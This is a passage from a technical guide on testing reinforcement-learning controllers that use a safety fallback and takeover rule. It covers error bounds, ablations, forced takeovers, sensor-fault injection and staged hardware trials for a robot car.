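The bound on the error usually comes from data, but later errors can exceed the largest one recorded. If 1,000 recorded errors and all future ones come from the same distribution, each future error has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the recorded maximum. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second makes 180,000 in an hour, so it should exceed that maximum about 180 times. Most of these errors may be only slightly larger, and few will occur near an obstacle, but a guarantee based on the recorded maximum no longer holds for every step.

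A more serious problem is that future errors come from a different distribution when the fallback is in control, because the recordings contain mostly normal driving, while the fallback brakes hard or turns sharply in rare situations. Engineers should measure the error separately during such manoeuvres and add the reserve that those measurements require. A neural model needs the same check, because good average predictions do not establish the bound e.

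### A test protocol

Before testing, the engineer should write down what counts as a violation, what failure rate is acceptable, and how many trials are needed to show that the controller meets that rate. All weights and thresholds should then stay fixed. If a failure leads to a change in the controller, the trial count restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

#### Remove one part at a time

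Every version in the following table should be tested with the same starting states and disturbances as the full system. Versions that require new training need several runs each.

| Version | What the difference from the full system measures |
|---|---|
| Fallback switched off after training | How far the finished system depends on the fallback |
| Fallback absent during training and testing | Its effect on learning and on the finished system together |
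| Trained fallback replaced by a simple rule, such as full braking | Whether training a second policy was worth the effort |
| Takeovers at random times, equally frequent and equally long | Whether the takeover rule chooses the right moments |
| Safety terms removed from the primary policy's objective, fallback kept | How much safety comes from the primary policy's own training |

The random takeovers are a useful check because a fallback that brakes often slows any vehicle, and slower vehicles have fewer accidents. If random braking prevents as many collisions as the takeover rule does, the rule adds no safety benefit.

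For each version, the results should list successes, episodes with a violation, the worst violation, and episodes in which the system got stuck. A combined score can follow these figures but shouldn't replace them.

#### Count takeovers and their outcomes

Violations can be rare because the primary policy stays out of danger or because the fallback repeatedly takes over. To distinguish these cases, the log should record how often takeovers occur, how long they last, what triggered them, and whether the primary policy returned to the same danger soon afterwards.

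Ordinary episodes may provide little evidence about the fallback. If one episode in 50 includes a takeover, 300 episodes contain only about six. Even if the fallback succeeds in all six, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%.

#### Force takeovers from hard states

The engineer can get more data by starting episodes in states where the fallback must act at once. Saved states from earlier takeovers are a good source because the primary policy has reached them. Small changes to speed, position and load then produce harder versions. For the car, a sensible series would be 10, 5, 2 and 0 m of spare distance. The distance at which the success rate starts to drop shows how early the takeover rule must trigger.

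With a simulator and a good planner, one can check whether any action sequence after the takeover would have avoided the violation. This distinguishes the fallback's mistakes from takeovers that came too late.

The probability of a violation in an ordinary episode is at most

$$P(\text{takeover})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{takeover})+P(\text{violation before any takeover}).$$

If takeovers happen in 2% of episodes and all 300 forced takeovers succeed, the first term is below about 0.02%, provided that the forced states are at least as hard as the natural ones. Forced takeovers provide no evidence about the second term, which covers dangers that the takeover rule missed. After 300 ordinary episodes without a failure, that term could still be as high as 1%. The engineer therefore needs a separate set of episodes that begin near danger with the primary policy in control, to test whether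 the rule reacts in time.

#### Add faults to sensing and dynamics

The primary policy, the takeover rule and the fallback often read the same sensors, so one false reading can make all three fail. The next table shows a car at 20 m/s whose fallback brakes fully as soon as the reported distance is 40 m, which is just enough to stop on a dry road with perfect sensors and instant brakes.

| Fault | Effect | Speed at impact |
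|---|---|---|
| Distance reading is 2 m too long | Braking starts at 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Distance reading is 0.2 s old | Braking starts at 36 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.3 s late | Braking starts at 34 m | 7.7 m/s |
| First three faults together | Braking starts at 28 m | 11 m/s |
| Wet road halves the deceleration | Car needs 80 m to stop | 14 m/s |

A reserve of 6 m would prevent a collision if any one of the first three faults occurred alone, but not if all three occurred together. Tests should therefore combine faults that are likely to occur together, such as a blurred camera and a slippery road, which rain can cause at the same time. They should also include missing readings, a sensor that repeats its last value, and a fault that begins during a takeover. A separate sensor for the takeover rule, even a crude one, can protect against some of these cases.

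#### Move to hardware in stages

At first, a person can operate the robot while the takeover rule and the fallback run without controlling it. The log records when the rule would have taken over and which action the fallback would have chosen. This can reveal false alarms at no risk, but not whether the fallback's actions would have worked.

The first forced takeovers on the real machine should happen at low speed, with soft obstacles or a safety tether. From 5 m/s the car needs only 2.5 m to stop, so mistakes are likely to do much less damage. At each stage, the engineer should compare the measured stopping distances, takeover frequency and prediction errors with those from simulation. If takeovers are three times as frequent as in simulation, the simulated failure rate no longer applies, even if the robot has not had an accident.
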